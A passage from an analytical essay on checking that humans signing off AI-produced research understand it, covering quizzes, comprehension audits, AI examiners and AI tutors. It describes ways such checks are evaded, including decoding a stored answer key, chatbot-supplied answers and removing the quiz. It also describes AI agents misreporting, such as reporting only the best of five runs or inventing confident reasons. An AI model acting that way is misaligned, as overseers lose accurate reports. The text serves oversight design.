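| Select the names that occur in your code | 70% | 79% |
| Choose which of two equivalent snippets is yours | 59% | 96% |
| Say what a snippet is for | 63% | 86% |
| Predict what would happen if a snippet changed | 74% | 75% |

The agent users had built more accurate games, so the quality of their games did not reveal how little they understood. They were only slightly better than chance at recognising their own code. Recognition questions were the most revealing kind in the study, but they are a poor choice for an approver. Both snippets do the same thing, so a person can forget which one they used and still understand the program. These questions mainly test whether someone has paid attention to the code. The questions about purpose also separated the two groups, and they test something an approver needs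 to know.

The questions about changes did not separate the groups. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood what the website did but not its code. Both explanations are plausible. The questions displayed the relevant snippet, and general knowledge was enough to answer some of them, such as one about what happens to a page when someone removes the rule that centres its contents. The question about 20 more deceptive answers has the same weakness. A question about a change is useful if the approver needs to know this particular piece of work to answer it.

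### When the answer key is wrong

If the AI writing the questions misreads the work, it will mark wrong answers as right. Suppose it assumes that the honesty script drops unparseable answers, as many scripts do, and writes the answer key to match. An approver who has traced the script and knows it counts them as honest will fail the question, while one who shares the AI's assumption will pass. A commenter on PR Quiz asked what to do when the AI makes such a mistake, and nobody replied. Commit Comprehension Gate only compares the author's choices with the stored key, so an author who sees that the key is wrong must either enter the wrong answer or change the code to get new questions.

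Such mistakes need not be common. Balepur and colleagues wrote their questions about purpose and changes as templates and had an AI fill in the details from each student's code. The listed answer was correct in all 40 of these questions that they checked, and in 94% to 100% of those they checked of other kinds. But their students had all built the same small game, and research contributions vary much more. Even if only 5% of listed answers were wrong, about one in seven three-question quizzes would contain at least one wrong answer. If approvers had to answer every question correctly to pass, one who understood the work perfectly would fail such a quiz.

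The AI should have to cite the line of code or log entry behind each answer, so that a person can check the answer key before anyone takes the quiz. Approvers also need a way to dispute questions, and the organisation should drop any question they are right to dispute.

A question that the AI never asked is harder to notice. An AI that sees nothing wrong with counting unparseable answers as honest has no reason to ask about them, and if it is similar to the AI that wrote the script, it may well make the same assumptions. Templates can help here too. If people decide in advance that every quiz must cover what the analysis excluded or reclassified, what would reverse the conclusion and what the team did not run, the AI has to look for those things in every contribution.

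### When an AI supplies the answers

Several readers responded to PR Quiz by proposing to have an AI answer the questions. This is a serious objection, because an AI that can write a quiz about a piece of work can usually answer one too. *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024) examined how ChatGPT answered questions about students' code.

Commit Comprehension Gate accepts answers only from the account that opened the pull request. IslandBytes claims that this stops bots from getting through, but the person using the account could still copy answers from a chatbot. They may not even need a chatbot, because the tool stores the answer key in the same comment as the questions. The key is hidden on the page, but anyone who opens the comment's source can decode it. In the PR Quiz discussion, one reader pointed out that a developer could also submit a change that removes the quiz, and another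 replied that a fixed rule could require human review of any such change.

Researchers avoid this problem by controlling the quiz conditions. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), participants who had studied code with an AI tool lost access to the tool before the quiz. They could still see the code, but they had only two to three minutes for four questions, which discouraged them from putting off reading it until the quiz. For important approvals, an organisation could supervise the quiz on a computer that displays the report, the code and the logs but has no AI assistant. A time limit without supervision achieves little, because a chatbot can answer in seconds.

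An unsupervised quiz can still help an approver who wants to know what they have missed. But a pass is weak evidence that they could have answered without help, and the organisation should not record it as strong evidence.

### Guessing and repeated attempts

An approver who guesses blindly on three questions with four options each has a 1 in 64 chance of getting all three right and passing. But few approvers guess blindly, and one who can rule out two options per question, perhaps from skimming the report, has a 1 in 8 chance. With three attempts on fresh questions, that approver's chance of passing rises to 1 − (7/8)³, or about 33%.

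The table extends the calculation to five questions and adds an approver who understands the work and gets each question right 90% of the time. An approver must answer every question correctly to pass, and every attempt uses new questions.

| Quiz | Guesses blindly | Rules out two options | Understands the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 questions, 1 attempt | 1.6% | 12.5% | 73% |
| 3 questions, 3 attempts | 4.6% | 33% | 98% |
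| 5 questions, 1 attempt | 0.1% | 3% | 59% |
| 5 questions, 3 attempts | 0.3% | 9% | 93% |

The quiz fails many people who understand the work if they get only one attempt. With three attempts at three questions, it passes a third of those who have only skimmed the work. Five questions and three attempts are a better compromise, though they make the quiz longer. These figures are calculated on the assumption that getting one question right does not make getting another right more likely. An organisation would have to try the quiz on real approvers to learn its sensitivity (the share of hollow approvals it fails) and its false-fail rate (the share of approvers it fails among those who understand the work well).

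The calculation also assumes new questions for every attempt. Commit Comprehension Gate allows unlimited attempts at the same questions until the code changes. If there are three questions with four options each, and the tool reports only whether all the answers are correct, an author can pass by trying at most 64 combinations. If it marks each question separately, four attempts are enough.

More plausible wrong options reduce guessing without making the quiz longer, because someone who has only skimmed the report can rule out fewer of them. The quiz can also let approvers select several options and deduct points for wrong ones, as *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) did in some of its questions about an unfamiliar codebase.

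### What people learn from the quiz

Repeated attempts make more sense if the quiz is also meant to teach. The closest evidence comes from medical research, where people often sign consent forms they have not understood. In *Interactive Informed Consent*, Rowbotham, Astin and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned people to a paper consent form or a tablet version with a video and a quiz of seven four-option questions. After a wrong answer, the tablet returned them to the relevant passage before they tried again. After three tries it moved on, so nobody had to pass.

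Of the 75 patients who took part, 55 completed a test the next day. Those who had used the tablet answered 75% of the questions correctly, against 58% for those who had read the paper form. The gap was 22 percentage points on questions that had appeared in the quiz (85% against 63%) and about 14 points on new ones (68% against 54%). The quiz may not explain the whole difference, since the tablet users also watched the video and, across the whole study, spent about ten minutes longer on the material.

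A smaller group of 14 research professionals, most of them members of a board that reviews studies on human subjects, may resemble approvers more closely. The tablet users in this group did much better on questions from the quiz (90% against 53%) but only a little better on the rest (68% against 59%). With so few people the difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that experts may learn little beyond what the quiz covers. If the same holds for research approvals, a quiz about the size of the training run will not help approvers find the 20 unparseable answers.

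Other trials of consent quizzes are few and small. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) found only three randomized tests of quizzes or similar feedback. In one, with 100 elderly volunteers, those who had to repeat a quiz up to three times if they made mistakes scored 89%, compared with 69% for the others. The other two, with 24 and 32 participants, found gains of about ten points, too small to rule out chance in groups of that size.

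When an approver makes a mistake, the gate should send them back to the relevant part of the work and then ask a new question about the same point. Repeating the old question would mainly test whether they remember the correction.

### What a pass should unlock

Both code tools permit the merge once the person has passed, even if the correct answers reveal a problem. For example, the research lead might correctly write that the script counted 20 unparseable answers as honest, that nobody had read them, and that reading them could erase the improvement. The lead would pass, and the gate would release a report that the lead now has good reason to distrust.

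After the approver passes, a gate for research should instead show them their answers and let them decide whether they still want to sign. In PR Quiz, the reviewer approves the change before seeing any questions, so they would have to reverse a decision they made in front of their colleagues. It is easier to withhold a signature that nobody has seen yet, and the research lead could then send the report back until someone has read the 20 answers.

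## Having the approver explain the work back

An approver who explains the work aloud has to decide what matters and how the parts connect, and the listener can ask about anything that sounds vague. This can expose gaps that a quiz could miss, since a quiz covers only what its writer thought to ask. It takes a second person's time, so a team may want to start with a version that fits into its existing reviews.

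### A walk-through during ordinary review

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) advises software teams to use code review as a "comprehension gate". The reviewer asks the change's author to explain the reasoning behind it and the assumptions it relies on. If the author can't, the team doesn't reject the change for that reason, but resolves the gap in understanding before merging.

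The advice comes from a review of what practitioners write online about "cognitive debt", the gap between what a team understands about its software and what it needs to understand to work on it. The researchers screened 135 sources, scored them on criteria such as the writer's expertise and the evidence offered, and kept 76 dated between February 2025 and September 2026. Most were articles by individual practitioners (58), and 11 came from companies or vendors. Tavantzis and colleagues did not count how often each view appeared, because people who publish on the subject may be unusually keen on AI or unusually wary of it. The review is good evidence that practitioners have thought of the comprehension gate, but it did not test whether this or any other practice works.

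One source says the author should be able to explain the normal case, the ways the code can fail, and the choice of approach. Another suggests a quarterly exercise in which the team finds the files that change most often, checks which of them came from AI, and tests whether two engineers can explain each one. Tavantzis and colleagues add that a team shouldn't use comprehension scores to judge individuals, since developers would then have a reason to hide what they don't know.

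In all of this, the author explains the work. This is less helpful when the author is an AI agent, because an AI may "invent a confident-sounding reason", as one practitioner puts it. The approver should instead explain the work to a colleague who has looked at it. Rane (2026), in *AI Has Not Made Computer Science Assessment Obsolete*, offers three questions that would fit into a few minutes of an existing review: how does it work, where might it fail, and how did you test it? Rane, a schoolteacher, gives no data, but says that in his experience students who pasted in an AI's answer "stall on the first nontrivial line".

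*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that people often take "How does it work?" as a question about how to operate something, so an approver might answer it by describing how to launch the experiment and read the results page. It is safer to ask the approver to follow one item from start to finish instead. In the honesty report, where a script scored a retrained model's answers, the approver could take a single answer and explain each step until it counts towards the reported 7%. They would soon have to say what happens when the script can't parse the answer.

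### How a comprehension audit runs

Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, a much more demanding explain-back in which independent auditors with the technical knowledge of subject experts examine the people who directed the work. An approver from outside that group should have to attend as well.

The auditors prepare without telling the team. They read the specifications, experiment design, code, results and development history, and look for records showing that somebody understood the work at the time, such as a note explaining a decision. They may use AI to navigate the material, but they have to learn enough to run the meeting themselves. Then they write an agenda of topics and possible follow-up questions. Nobody who contributed to the work or supervised it in a meaningful way may audit it.

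The auditors notify the team only after this. The organisation proposes who will attend, and the auditors compare the names with the development history. They can summon someone who did a material part of the work and disregard an attendee who did none of it. The meeting must take place soon enough after the notice that the team can't make up for a lack of understanding beforehand, but Bodkin and colleagues don't specify a number of days.

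The meeting has a time limit, for example ninety minutes. The auditors ask open questions about what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way, what it depends on, how it fails and how it changed. An auditor restates each answer so that the contributor can correct any misunderstanding, then asks a follow-up question. Restating probably also helps with vague answers, because the auditor has to turn them into definite claims that the contributor can accept or reject.

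The contributors can use AI only to find and display files while answering, and they disclose anything they learned later. The auditors compare the effort an answer took with the difficulty of the question, so a long search for a basic fact would count against the team. They can depart from the agenda whenever an answer suggests a gap. If nobody present knows about a topic, they can call in a colleague who does, schedule a second conversation or drop the subject.

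Bodkin and colleagues want the check to have the tone of a blameless postmortem, a meeting where engineers work out why something broke without punishing anyone. Failing the check should not lead to disciplinary action or affect anyone's performance review.

### What passes and what fails

The auditors grade five topics. The table condenses the rubric.

| Topic | A passing team | A failing team |
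|---|---|---|
| Architecture and design | Describes the components and datasets and how they work together, and answers questions about the main decisions | Cannot justify an important design decision, or answers wrongly or evasively |
| Software implementation | Explains what the code does, including in unusual cases, how that compares with the specification, and what the tests cover | Has significant gaps about how the code behaves, or cannot defend the testing |
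| Process | Explains why the work changed along the way, what the trade-offs were and how the team handled surprises | Cannot explain how it made a key decision, or answers wrongly or evasively |
| Key findings | Knows the main results and how the team derived them | Lacks reasonable familiarity with the results, or answers wrongly or evasively |
| Analysis of results | Knows which evaluations the team ran, what went wrong and what it did in response, and can reason about a weakness that an auditor raises | Lacks reasonable familiarity with the analysis, or answers wrongly or evasively |

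The standard is stricter for the first three topics than for the findings and analysis. Only one person on the team needs to give an adequate answer. Suppose an auditor asks the research lead on the honesty report whether anything unusual happened during scoring. The lead would pass by saying, "The script couldn't parse 20 of the retrained model's answers and counted them as honest." If the lead said, "No, it ran cleanly," that would fail because it is wrong about the analysis.

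Most answers will be harder to grade. The rubric depends heavily on words like "significant" and "important", which two auditors may read differently, and Bodkin and colleagues admit it is immature. For every topic except software implementation, the rubric explicitly makes a wrong or evasive answer a ground for failure, yet in their own worked example a wrong answer about software helps to fail the team.

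### Case A: a good overview and a wrong answer

That example is Case A, a fictional audit. An AI model drafted both Case A and Case B, and the researchers edited them. In Case A, a five-person team has built a harness, a program that runs many fine-tuning experiments automatically. The harness trains a model under each configuration, scores the models and sends the best one to a queue of models for other teams to evaluate. Coding agents wrote about 70% of the code over six weeks.

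The team lead describes the whole harness fluently. It gives each run a composite score that combines accuracy, a safety score and the pass rate on regression tests, which check that old abilities still work. An auditor asks why the team combined these measures instead of requiring a minimum on each. The lead answers well enough to pass, saying that separate minimums held up too many experiments and that the team tuned the weights on six earlier sets of runs.

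The auditor then asks what happens to a run that stops early. The lead says the harness excludes it from the ranking. The auditor asks to see where, and a contributor opens the scoring code and finds that it instead fills in each missing measure with the median from the runs that finished. An unfinished run can therefore beat finished ones on measures it never produced. The auditor asks whether this has ever happened, and the lead doesn't know.

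Some invented scores show how it could happen. For simplicity, the composite here is a plain average.

| Run | Accuracy | Regression tests | Safety | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, finished | 80 | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| B, finished | 70 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| C, finished | 75 | 85 | 80 | 80 |
| D, stopped early | 82 | missing, filled in as 85 | missing, filled in as 80 | 82.3 |

Run D wins because it is slightly more accurate. The harness then passes it on to other teams, although nobody has measured its safety score, which could be 20.

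The team passes the architecture part of the audit but fails the software implementation part, and so fails overall. Before the harness can promote models again, the team has to find out whether the harness ever promoted an unfinished run, correct the scoring, and show that they now understand it.

The case partly supports Bodkin and colleagues' view that an examiner needs follow-up questions and not a fixed questionnaire. The team would have passed a questionnaire about the overall design. It would also have passed one whose answer key came from the documentation, if the documentation described unfinished runs as excluded. But the lead gave the wrong answer as soon as the auditor asked about runs that stop early, so a questionnaire with that question and a correct answer key would have caught the error too. The follow-ups also made the team compare its answer with the code, which would have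 shown the right answer even if the auditor had shared the lead's assumption. Finally, they revealed that nobody knew whether the flaw had already done damage, a question that only makes sense to ask once the flaw has been found.

The project had looked healthy by the usual measures. The automated tests passed, somebody reviewed every pull request, and reviews took a normal amount of time. But tests only check behaviour that someone thought to specify, and an agent may well write a test that treats the median rule as correct. The review figures record that a review took place and how long it took, but not whether the reviewer asked about unfinished runs. Bodkin and colleagues overstate the case when they write that every process metric was green, since the auditors picked the team after its merged volume had tripled and its review comments per line had fallen. Those two figures gave the auditors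 a reason to look, but were not evidence of what they would find.

The case was written to illustrate the method, so it can't show how often an audit would find such a gap. The nearest evidence on that comes from psychology, medicine and teaching.

### What explaining does to the explainer

People tend to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original experiments by Rozenblit and Keil, in which participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they had tried to explain. They overestimated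 their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures like cooking pasta. Other researchers have found the illusion in experts as well as novices.

Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again in three preregistered studies with 607 participants. Power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on this illusion, so a senior approver is probably about as prone to it as a junior one. Easy access to AI may be a bigger problem, because *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they already know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

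An approver can benefit from explaining the work even with nobody listening. Before signing, they could write out one mechanism step by step without AI help, then reconsider whether they are ready. This takes little effort and may correct unintentional overconfidence. But it doesn't supply the missing understanding, and an approver who notices a gap can still sign.

Clinicians use a similar exercise called teach-back. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* describes how the clinician explains something, asks the patient to repeat what they understood, corrects any misunderstandings and checks again, as many times as necessary. Beforehand, the clinician makes a "framing statement" that presents the exercise as a check on how well the two are communicating, which may make mistakes less embarrassing. A colleague hearing a walk-through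 could similarly say that they want to find out whether the report explains the experiment clearly.

The evidence on whether teach-back improves knowledge is mixed. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* cites a nurse-led programme after which patients knew more about heart failure at both seven and 90 days. But *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* cites a meta-analysis of studies with adult patients and their carers that found no consistent effect on knowledge. The certainty of that evidence was low to very low, partly because the studies differed so much. The definition of teach-back also varies between studies.

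As a test, teach-back has the same weakness as a repeated quiz question, because patients may pass it from memory. An examiner could ask about a new case instead. For example, after the team lead has learned about the median rule in Case A, the examiner could ask what would happen if half of the runs stopped early.

### How far examiners agree

An oral examination is only useful if the result doesn't depend too much on who asks the questions. *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam* (Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 102 studies of oral examinations in medicine and related fields. Only 15 of the studies reported agreement between examiners, which ranged from 0.47 to 0.82 on scales where 1 is perfect agreement. In one comparison, agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.82 after the examiners received training or adopted standard procedures.

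Oral examinations seem to be much more reliable when they are structured. *Structured viva validity, reliability, and acceptability as an assessment tool* cites a source that puts their reliability at 0.7 to 0.8 when examiners use a structured rating procedure, and at 0.3 to 0.4 when they don't. Examiners who follow the same structure can still differ in severity. In *Enhancing medical assessment strategies*, two sets of marks for the same 151 students in a structured examination averaged 6.26 and 5.78, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

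Examiners agree more when they follow a script, but a fully scripted audit could miss a flaw like the one in Case A, which the auditor found by pursuing an answer. A reasonable compromise is to script the opening questions, set the grading rules in advance, and let the auditor choose the follow-ups. Two auditors should grade each topic separately before they discuss it, as Bodkin and colleagues plan to do in a pilot.

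If nearly every team passes, auditors could meet the pilot's target of at least 90% agreement on topic grades by chance. Two auditors who each passed 95% of topics at random would agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²). The pilot should also report a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and the auditors should practise on recordings that include some clear failures.

Torab-Miandoab and colleagues also report that an oral examination needs six to ten cases or examiners to reach a reliability of 0.80. An audit covers one contribution and has perhaps two auditors. The comparison is a little unfair, because a medical oral examination uses a few cases to judge how someone will handle all the others, while an audit only has to judge whether a team understands the contribution under review. But it is still a good reason not to conclude from one bad meeting that a team has lost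 track of the rest of its work.

### Nerves, fluency and second languages

Some people understand an experiment well but explain it badly. Student anxiety was a concern in 42 of the 102 studies that Torab-Miandoab and colleagues reviewed, and 15 raised concerns about equity, such as language barriers and gender or racial bias. An approver who speaks well can also make a shallow understanding sound thorough, as the team lead did in Case A until the auditor asked to see the code. For sign-off, this opposite error is at least as worrying.

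Bodkin and colleagues tell auditors to allow for anxiety, disability and language barriers, and to give people time. It helps if the auditor restates answers, because a contributor with limited English can then confirm a clear version of what they meant. Asking people to point to the relevant line or log entry would also help, since it relies less on speech and is harder to bluff.

Rane recommends letting people choose between speaking and writing, giving them the general form of the questions in advance, and letting them practise when nothing is at stake. Practice may well reduce nerves. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites experience in large computing courses, where students' stress fell after their first oral examination. An organisation could hold practice meetings on old contributions, which would also train its auditors.

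### Cramming and rehearsed answers

Advance notice makes the meeting fairer but also gives approvers time to cram. Cramming does no harm before sign-off, when the meeting is partly meant to help them learn the material. But an approver who studies with an AI tutor the evening before an audit could seem to have understood more than they did when they signed.

The audit guards against cheating mainly through short notice, follow-up questions that depart from the agenda, and a search for records from the time of the work. None of these fully prevents it. With AI help, a capable engineer could learn a lot about a medium-sized contribution in two days, and a team that expects audits may start having its agents write convincing decision notes. The blameless tone reduces the motive to cheat, but a failed audit still delays the team's release.

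Follow-up questions are more useful against rehearsed answers if they change the situation. Rane has students predict what their program will do with a new input, or adapt it to a new constraint. In Case A, an auditor could ask what the harness would do if only one run finished. A memorised description of the scoring rule doesn't include the answer, but someone who understands the rule can work out that every unfinished run would get the finished run's scores for whatever it was missing.

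Publishing the general questions is therefore fairly safe. Every team can know that an auditor will ask how the work fails and what the analysis left out, because preparing for those questions means learning about the work. The specific cases should stay secret, and each audit needs new ones. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues found that pass rates rose from 75% to 100% over repeated assessments, and some of such gains may come from getting used to the examination.

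### An AI as the examiner

An AI could review far more explanations than human auditors have time for, and two university courses have tried using one this way. In *Explain Your Code*, an AI examined 247 students on programs they had written, in 546 sittings. It asked three questions about specific lines of each student's code, making them harder or easier depending on the answers, and the students typed their replies within 16 minutes. The questions came from a list of topics. Staff had removed any topic on which students could answer questions from the assignment instructions alone.

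A separate AI graded the transcripts. Its scores were almost uncorrelated with the quality of the code (−0.07) but moderately correlated with the students' grade averages (0.42). The examination may have measured understanding that the code didn't reveal, or it may have rewarded general ability or clear writing. Comparing the scores with those of human examiners could help separate these explanations, but the researchers leave that for future work.

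*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes oral exams given to two groups of New York University students, one of 36 and one of 37. An AI questioned each student about their own project and then about a case from the course. The exams averaged 22 minutes in the first group and 30 in the second. Three models from different companies graded the transcripts, read each other's reasoning and graded again.

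| | First group, before | First group, after | Second group, before | Second group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three models gave the same rating | 29% | 74% | 49% | 86% |

Before the discussion, Gemini gave the first group an average of 16.3 points out of 20 and Claude gave 13.0. Gemini's average was still about a point higher afterwards. The closer agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models had seen each other's scores and may have settled on the same mistake. Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge this, and they send examinations to a human when the two models that normally agree differ by more than a point. They also advise against letting an AI make random choices, and after the first group they used ordinary code to pick each student's case.

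Neither study shows that an AI can tell whether a researcher understands an experiment. Both examined students, whose teachers had set the assignments and knew roughly what a good answer would contain. An AI examiner is still better than none for an approver who wants to practise, or for a small change that nobody would otherwise ask about. Bodkin and colleagues let auditors use AI to navigate and support their analysis, but require them to conduct the meeting and grade it from their own understanding, which seems right for important approvals. The grading AI in *Explain Your Code* saw only the code that the examining AI had quoted, so it had little chance of catching the examiner's mistakes. If an examining AI had misread the scoring code in Case A, it could have accepted the lead's answer about unfinished runs.

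## Having an AI tutor the approver before sign-off

A quiz or oral exam can show that an approver doesn't understand a piece of work, but someone still has to teach them. Colleagues are often busy, and if AI agents did most of the research, there may be nobody to ask. An AI tutor is always available and can search all the code and logs for an answer. However, it could teach the approver something false so convincingly that they sign off on the work.

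### How a session could run

*StudentBench* (2026) is a useful model. It compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring on material for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Each AI tutor used a student's first test to plan lessons, then taught the student live. The tutor had no access to the second test and was instructed not to speculate about its questions, so it couldn't raise scores by drilling the answers.

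Suppose an AI agent reports that filtering the training data raised a small model's score on a coding benchmark from 61 to 64. The agent trained five models on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. The five scored 60, 61, 61, 62 and 64, and the one scored 61. It reported only the best of the five. Their average is 61.6, so the improvement may just be luck.

The tutor would first find out what the approver already knows. It could ask why two training runs with the same settings get different scores, and how many models the agent trained. An approver who can answer only the first question can skip the lesson on randomness but needs to see the logs.

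The tutor would then teach the approver what is missing, working from the logs and code rather than the report. The report doesn't mention the other four runs, so a tutor that relied on it would leave them out too.

Before showing the five scores, the tutor would ask the approver to predict how far apart they are. An approver who expects a spread of half a point and then sees a spread of four points has reason to doubt a three-point improvement. If the tutor simply displayed the scores, the approver might glance at them and move on.

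Finally, the approver would take a test without the tutor, on questions the tutor has not seen, such as "If the agent trained four more models on unfiltered data, what scores would make you withdraw the claim?" The approver could still open the logs during the test. Someone other than the tutor has to write these questions, as carefully as those for any other quiz.

Announcing the test in advance probably helps. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* describes experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues in which people who handed mental work to a device did worse on a surprise memory test. When people knew the test was coming, the harm almost disappeared.

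### Why a summary is not enough

In *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, Litt (2026) suggests ways to understand agent-written code besides reading every change, including explanatory documents, quizzes and "micro-worlds" in which people can explore how something behaves. Willison (2026), a programmer who heard Litt speak, was struck by Litt's standard that people should understand enough to keep participating in the work. This standard is a little too low for an approver, because someone can suggest good follow-up experiments while believing a false result.

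Willison himself once released a slide-presentation app that an AI had written for him, then realised he knew nothing about how it worked, so he had an AI write a detailed walkthrough of the code. A tutoring session could start with a walkthrough, which is a convenient way to get an overview. But the AI decides what to include, and the reader doesn't have to do anything with it. An approver could read a whole walkthrough of the filtering experiment without learning that there were five runs.

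Kazemitabaar et al. (2024) warn that superficial engagement with AI-generated code can give learners an "illusion of learning". The predictions and the unaided test are meant to dispel that illusion before the approver signs.

### What developers learned with an AI assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied how people learn something new at work when they have an AI available. They recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who used Python every week but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that run several tasks at once. The engineers built two features with Trio and then took a quiz. Some had an AI assistant that could see their code and would write the correct solution on request. The others worked without AI.

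Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports that the group with AI assistance averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. A gap that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time if AI made no difference. The gap was widest on debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing queries to the assistant.

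Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | Below 40% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | Below 40% |
| Relied on it to debug or check their code | 4 | Below 40% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 65% or more |
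| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 65% or more |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% or more |

The study randomized only access to the AI. The engineers chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more skilled to begin with. The groups are also tiny. Only two people were in the group that worked most like an approver, who receives finished code and then asks about it.

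Even if the way people worked caused the difference, the better AI users scored only about as well as people who had no AI. The study therefore suggests how to avoid losing understanding when using an AI, but gives little reason to think that an AI improves it. Encouragingly, the people who asked only about concepts were the second-fastest group, behind those who had the AI write everything.

The engineers knew that a quiz was coming, but Shen and Tamkin encouraged them to work as fast as possible. An approver with a release waiting is under similar pressure, so announcing a test may not be enough to make them learn the material unless the organisation also sets aside time for it.

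The people who worked without AI made more errors, and Shen and Tamkin think that fixing those errors taught them debugging. Five participants in *The Comprehension Gap* also believed that their own mistakes had shown them where to look for faults later. An approver didn't do the work and so has no such mistakes to learn from, though making wrong predictions may be a partial substitute.

### Trials in which AI was meant to help people learn

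The results are better when learning is the main purpose. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly allowed or forbade AI during that time. Everyone then took a test without AI, and another, unannounced, a week later.

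Students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3%. Contractor and Reyes estimate that rule-breaking during the test could account for about a fifth of this gain. A week later the gap was 3.9 points, just short of statistical significance. Students who mostly had the AI explain things still tended to do better than those who mostly had it write for them, though again the students had chosen how to use it.

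Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 earlier randomised trials in which students took a test without AI. On average, AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations, which would move an average student ahead of about 58% of the comparison group. The effect varied widely. Five of the trials tested two ways of providing AI against no AI.

| Students and subject | AI with fewer restrictions | AI with more guidance or restrictions |
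|---|---|---|
| 839 Turkish high-school students, mathematics | −0.19 | −0.01 (withheld direct answers) |
| 275 German students, programming | −0.01 | −0.07 (gave structured help) |
| 95 undergraduates, construction engineering | 0.09 | 0.86 (came with a framework for writing prompts) |
| 572 British students, Esperanto | 0.04 | −0.12 (came with advice on using it to learn) |
| 334 German students, microeconomics | 0.34 | 0.13 (available only after ten minutes of reading) |

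The Turkish trial, by Bastani and colleagues, is the clearest warning. Students with unrestricted GPT-4 solved more practice problems than students with no AI, but then did worse in an exam that everyone took without AI. A version that withheld direct answers removed the harm but did not produce a benefit. Guidance made a large difference in the engineering trial, but in the other three the students with more guidance or restrictions scored slightly lower, so telling a chatbot to behave like a tutor does not guarantee that anyone learns more from it.

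Other trials tested purpose-built tutors. *StudentBench* found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), British pupils with access to an AI science tutor scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than pupils who revised as usual. But almost a third of the 929 pupils who took the first test missed the second, and more of them came from the group without the tutor. This may have distorted the result.

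*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 British pupils in which an AI drafted mathematics tutoring messages and human tutors could revise each one before it was sent. The pupils did at least as well as those taught by human tutors. The tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts with no more than two characters changed. They made larger changes to the rest, perhaps often for style, so the pupils never saw exactly what the AI would have taught them. An approver tutored by AI usually lacks this protection, because anyone who could check every message about a new experiment would be a better approver.

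### Do these results apply to experts?

There is less evidence on professionals, and it is mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not of junior ones. Senior lawyers may know enough to learn only from the good drafts. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a finding that call-centre staff who had worked with an AI kept their gains when it was unavailable. The lawyers and call-centre staff were doing work they already knew, whereas the engineers in Shen and Tamkin's trial were learning a new library.

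An approver may resemble the senior lawyers in one way and the engineers in another. A researcher who has trained models for ten years can still be new to the scoring script an agent wrote yesterday. The tutor's first questions matter because job title is a poor guide to what an approver needs to learn.

A bigger difficulty is that most of the trials taught settled material. The facts about gene editing were correct and the mathematics had known answers, so a student who believed everything a competent tutor said would do well on the tests. An approver must also notice when the lesson is wrong, and one who simply believed the tutor would not be checking the research.

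The tutor's task is also harder. A language model's training data contains many good explanations of gene editing, but none of an experiment that finished last week. The model has to work out what happened from the logs, and may misread them. The trials therefore give some reason to trust an AI to explain why training runs vary or what a benchmark measures, but much less reason to trust its judgement that a particular filter worked.

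### A tutor that shares the author model's mistakes

The tutor may be the same model that did the research, or a closely related one. If that model treats reporting the best of five runs as normal, the tutor may well do the same. It could tell the approver that teams often report their best run and that 64 shows what the filter can achieve. That would give an approver who was uneasy about the comparison an answer to their own objection.

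Experiments with AI assistance give reason for concern. In the study of programmers who judged AI-written assertions, low-quality explanations made people less accurate and more confident. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites another study, in which consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were correct less often than those who worked without it. The consultants had an assistant, not a tutor, but their professional knowledge, which approvers also have, did not protect them enough.

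An explanation can also make people more willing to accept correct results, which makes the harm easy to miss. As a made-up example, suppose 90 of 100 results are sound, and tutoring changes how often approvers accept them.

| | Without tutoring | With tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| Sound results accepted | 72 of 90 | 86 of 90 |
| Flawed results refused | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Correct decisions in total | 78 of 100 | 89 of 100 |

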